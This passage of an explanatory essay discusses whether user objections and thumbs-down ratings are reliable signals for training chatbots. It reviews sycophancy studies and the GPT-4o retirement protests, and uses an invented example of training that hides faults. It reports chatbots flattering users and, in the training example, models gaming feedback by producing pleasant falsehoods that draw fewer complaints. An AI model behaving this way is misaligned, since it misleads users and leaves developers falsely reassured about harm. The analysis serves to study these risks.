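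| Model that revised the answer | Judge chose the corrected version: planted errors | Judge chose the corrected version: real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 54.6% | 34% |
| Smaller model | 80.9% | 54% |

The judge did worst on faults that the larger model could not fix without help. Since the two models had similar abilities, a fault that one missed was probably hard for the other to see. Revisions made without feedback also contained more stylistic changes, which seem to have swayed the judge's assessments in their favor. User objections may therefore be most valuable where automated evaluation is least reliable.

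More detailed feedback also helped more. In a test on fewer examples, the smaller model fixed 49.2% of planted errors without feedback, 59.5% when told only that its answer was wrong, and 80.8% when told how to fix it. The larger model also gained less from vague feedback than from detailed feedback. A thumbs-down provides only vague feedback, so it leaves out much of what a model could learn from an objection. Even the vague feedback in this test was better than a real click, because it was always correct.

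These two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that automated judges often preferred answers written without the feedback. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that feedback adds little, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues attributed it partly to the judges. GPT-4 also scored the models that Liu and colleagues trained, so the same problem with the judging could have lowered those scores, but nobody has tested whether it did. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models and only had them revise individual answers. They also discarded objections that reflected one person's wishes, while Liu and colleagues kept such objections.

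Neither study shows that following an objection makes an answer better. In the real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted a revision as successful if it addressed what the user had said. If a user wrongly insisted that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and the model revised its answer to agree, the revision would count as a success. A developer who trains on written objections still has to check whether the objections are right.

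### Do people prefer flattery that serves them badly?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

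The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. People who received sycophantic replies considered themselves more in the right than the other group did, by 62% in the first experiment and 25% in the second. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 10%. Yet in both experiments they rated the quality of the replies about 9% higher and trusted the chatbot more.

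A developer who relied on those ratings would choose the sycophantic chatbot. Part of the harm would fall on the friend or partner who never got an apology and could not rate the conversation. However, the experiments measured what people said they intended to do, and the forum's verdicts are themselves opinions.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it and found the conversations more helpful. But by the end they were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried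 all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objectivity.

The newest of these experiments had the opposite result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in tasks such as investing money, forecasting share prices and giving to strangers. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, raising an argument 29 percentage points more often if it supported the user's initial leaning. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their leanings on average, and in tasks with a correct answer they became slightly more accurate. The chatbot apparently gave them enough useful information to outweigh its bias.

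The researchers instructed a second chatbot to be more sycophantic, and it raised supporting arguments 59 points more often. People found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They also seemed less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this was weaker.

These findings can all be true if people like some flattery but dislike too much. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may be close to the level users prefer. User ratings would then discourage crude flattery but favour the milder kind, which is harder to notice. The task probably also matters, since someone deciding how to invest wants a good return, while someone describing a quarrel may want an ally. None of the experiments counted thumbs-down clicks. If people also click thumbs-down less often on flattering advice that serves them badly, the likelihood ratio for that kind of harm falls below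 1, and the absence of a thumbs-down becomes weak evidence of it.

### The protests over GPT-4o

On 6–7 August 2025, just over three months after the failed update, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, thousands of people posted petitions and testimonials in protest, many under the hashtag #Keep4o (Lai, 2026, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*). Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying subscribers.

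The number of posts is a poor guide to how many people objected. The 1,482 English posts with the hashtag that Lai collected on X over nine days came from 381 accounts. According to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), 552 posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum in the week after GPT-5's release, or 11.3% of the total, complained about the removal of GPT-4o and the loss of control. Emotional use came up in at least 30.5% of the complaints about GPT-5, although another study had found that it made up 1.8% of all use. People who relied on GPT-4o for support may have lost the most, but they may also have been the most likely to post.

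OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. With roughly 900 million people using ChatGPT each week, that could still be several hundred thousand people. If the figure covers all users, the share was higher among the subscribers who could still select the model. Some business and education customers kept access until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

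量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that GPT-4o's supporters were still organising in October 2026, eight months after the model was withdrawn. One proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that others could run it. The report also says that OpenAI planned to withdraw, on 23 October, the oldest version available to software developers, so developers had kept some access long after February.

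One reading of the protests is that people had become attached to a flawed product, and that their anger partly reflected the harm it had done. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the campaign as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgment of the new model's abilities. It also cites a researcher's warning that people who bond with an emotionally attuned model may fight to keep it, which would make an unsafe model harder to withdraw. But the protesters were not defending the April 2025 update, which lasted only a few days.

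The other reading is that these users had lost something valuable. Lai found signs of attachment in about 27% of the posts and dependence on the model for work in about 13%, with some posts showing both. One person who used GPT-4o in a creative business called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Others had spent months learning how to get good results from it and had to start again. When OpenAI restored the model, it acknowledged that some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work. It also says that their feedback shaped the personality of later models.

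Both readings may be true of the same person. In the three-week study, people who used a sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it but became less satisfied with their social lives than people who used a neutral one. Such a person could lose real comfort when the chatbot disappeared and still be better off a year later.

Some of the anger may also be what users would feel at losing any familiar model. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that when OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5.6 in November 2026, users called it painful and said the replacement was worse. To learn whether withdrawing a model helps or harms its users, a company could withdraw it from randomly chosen groups at different times and compare their work, sleep and relationships. Counting posts can't show this, because people would protest whether the withdrawal helped or harmed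 them.

### Why training weakens the signal

A model can avoid objections by improving or by making its faults harder to notice. Training rewards both equally and tends to produce whichever is easier. Changing a few words can often remove a complaint about a rude tone, but removing a complaint about a false answer requires the model to have the correct information. The remaining complaints may then be less reliable evidence of harm than before.

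The invented example below shows how this can happen. Each of 100,000 replies has one reader, and readers respond to each kind of reply the same way before and after training. Training fixes 800 of the 1,000 faults that readers often notice. It also changes 5,000 accurate but unwelcome replies, such as bad news about a refund. It makes 4,000 of them gentler but still accurate, and turns the other 1,000 into pleasant but harmful falsehoods.

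| Kind of reply | Readers who object | Replies before | Objections before | Replies after | Objections after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and readers often notice | 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Harmful, but readers rarely notice | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Accurate but unwelcome | 5% | 10,000 | 500 | 5,000 | 250 |
| Everything else | 0.5% | 88,000 | 440 | 92,800 | 464 |
| Total | | 100,000 | 1,145 | 100,000 | 764 |

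Objections fall by a third after training, but harmful replies rise from 2,000 to 2,200. Objections also become weaker evidence of harm. The share that concern a harmful reply drops from 18% to 7%, and the likelihood ratio falls from about 11 to 3. A developer who kept using the ratio measured before training would greatly overestimate how strongly each new objection indicates harm, and the lower total would falsely reassure them.

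The result depends on the numbers. If training had fixed the visible faults and left the unwelcome replies unchanged, harm would have fallen. The likelihood ratio would still have dropped, because most of the remaining harm would be hard to see. A developer can't tell from the total which outcome has occurred.

Reward models also become outdated as the chatbot and its conversations change. One of the *CharacterFlywheel* reward models predicted annotators' choices correctly 72.5% of the time on data from the period it was trained on, but only 57.2% of the time on the next batch, less than a month later. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Adding new data restored the accuracy, so developers can keep a reward model current with people's preferences. But if users like pleasant falsehoods, new data from their clicks will only make the model better at predicting that preference.

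To find out whether harm has fallen along with the objections, a developer needs a measure that the model was not trained to improve. If pharmacists check medical replies, they should review replies from before and after each round of training without knowing which version of the model wrote them. They would need new questions each time, because a model trained on the old ones could learn to answer those correctly and still make the same mistakes on others.
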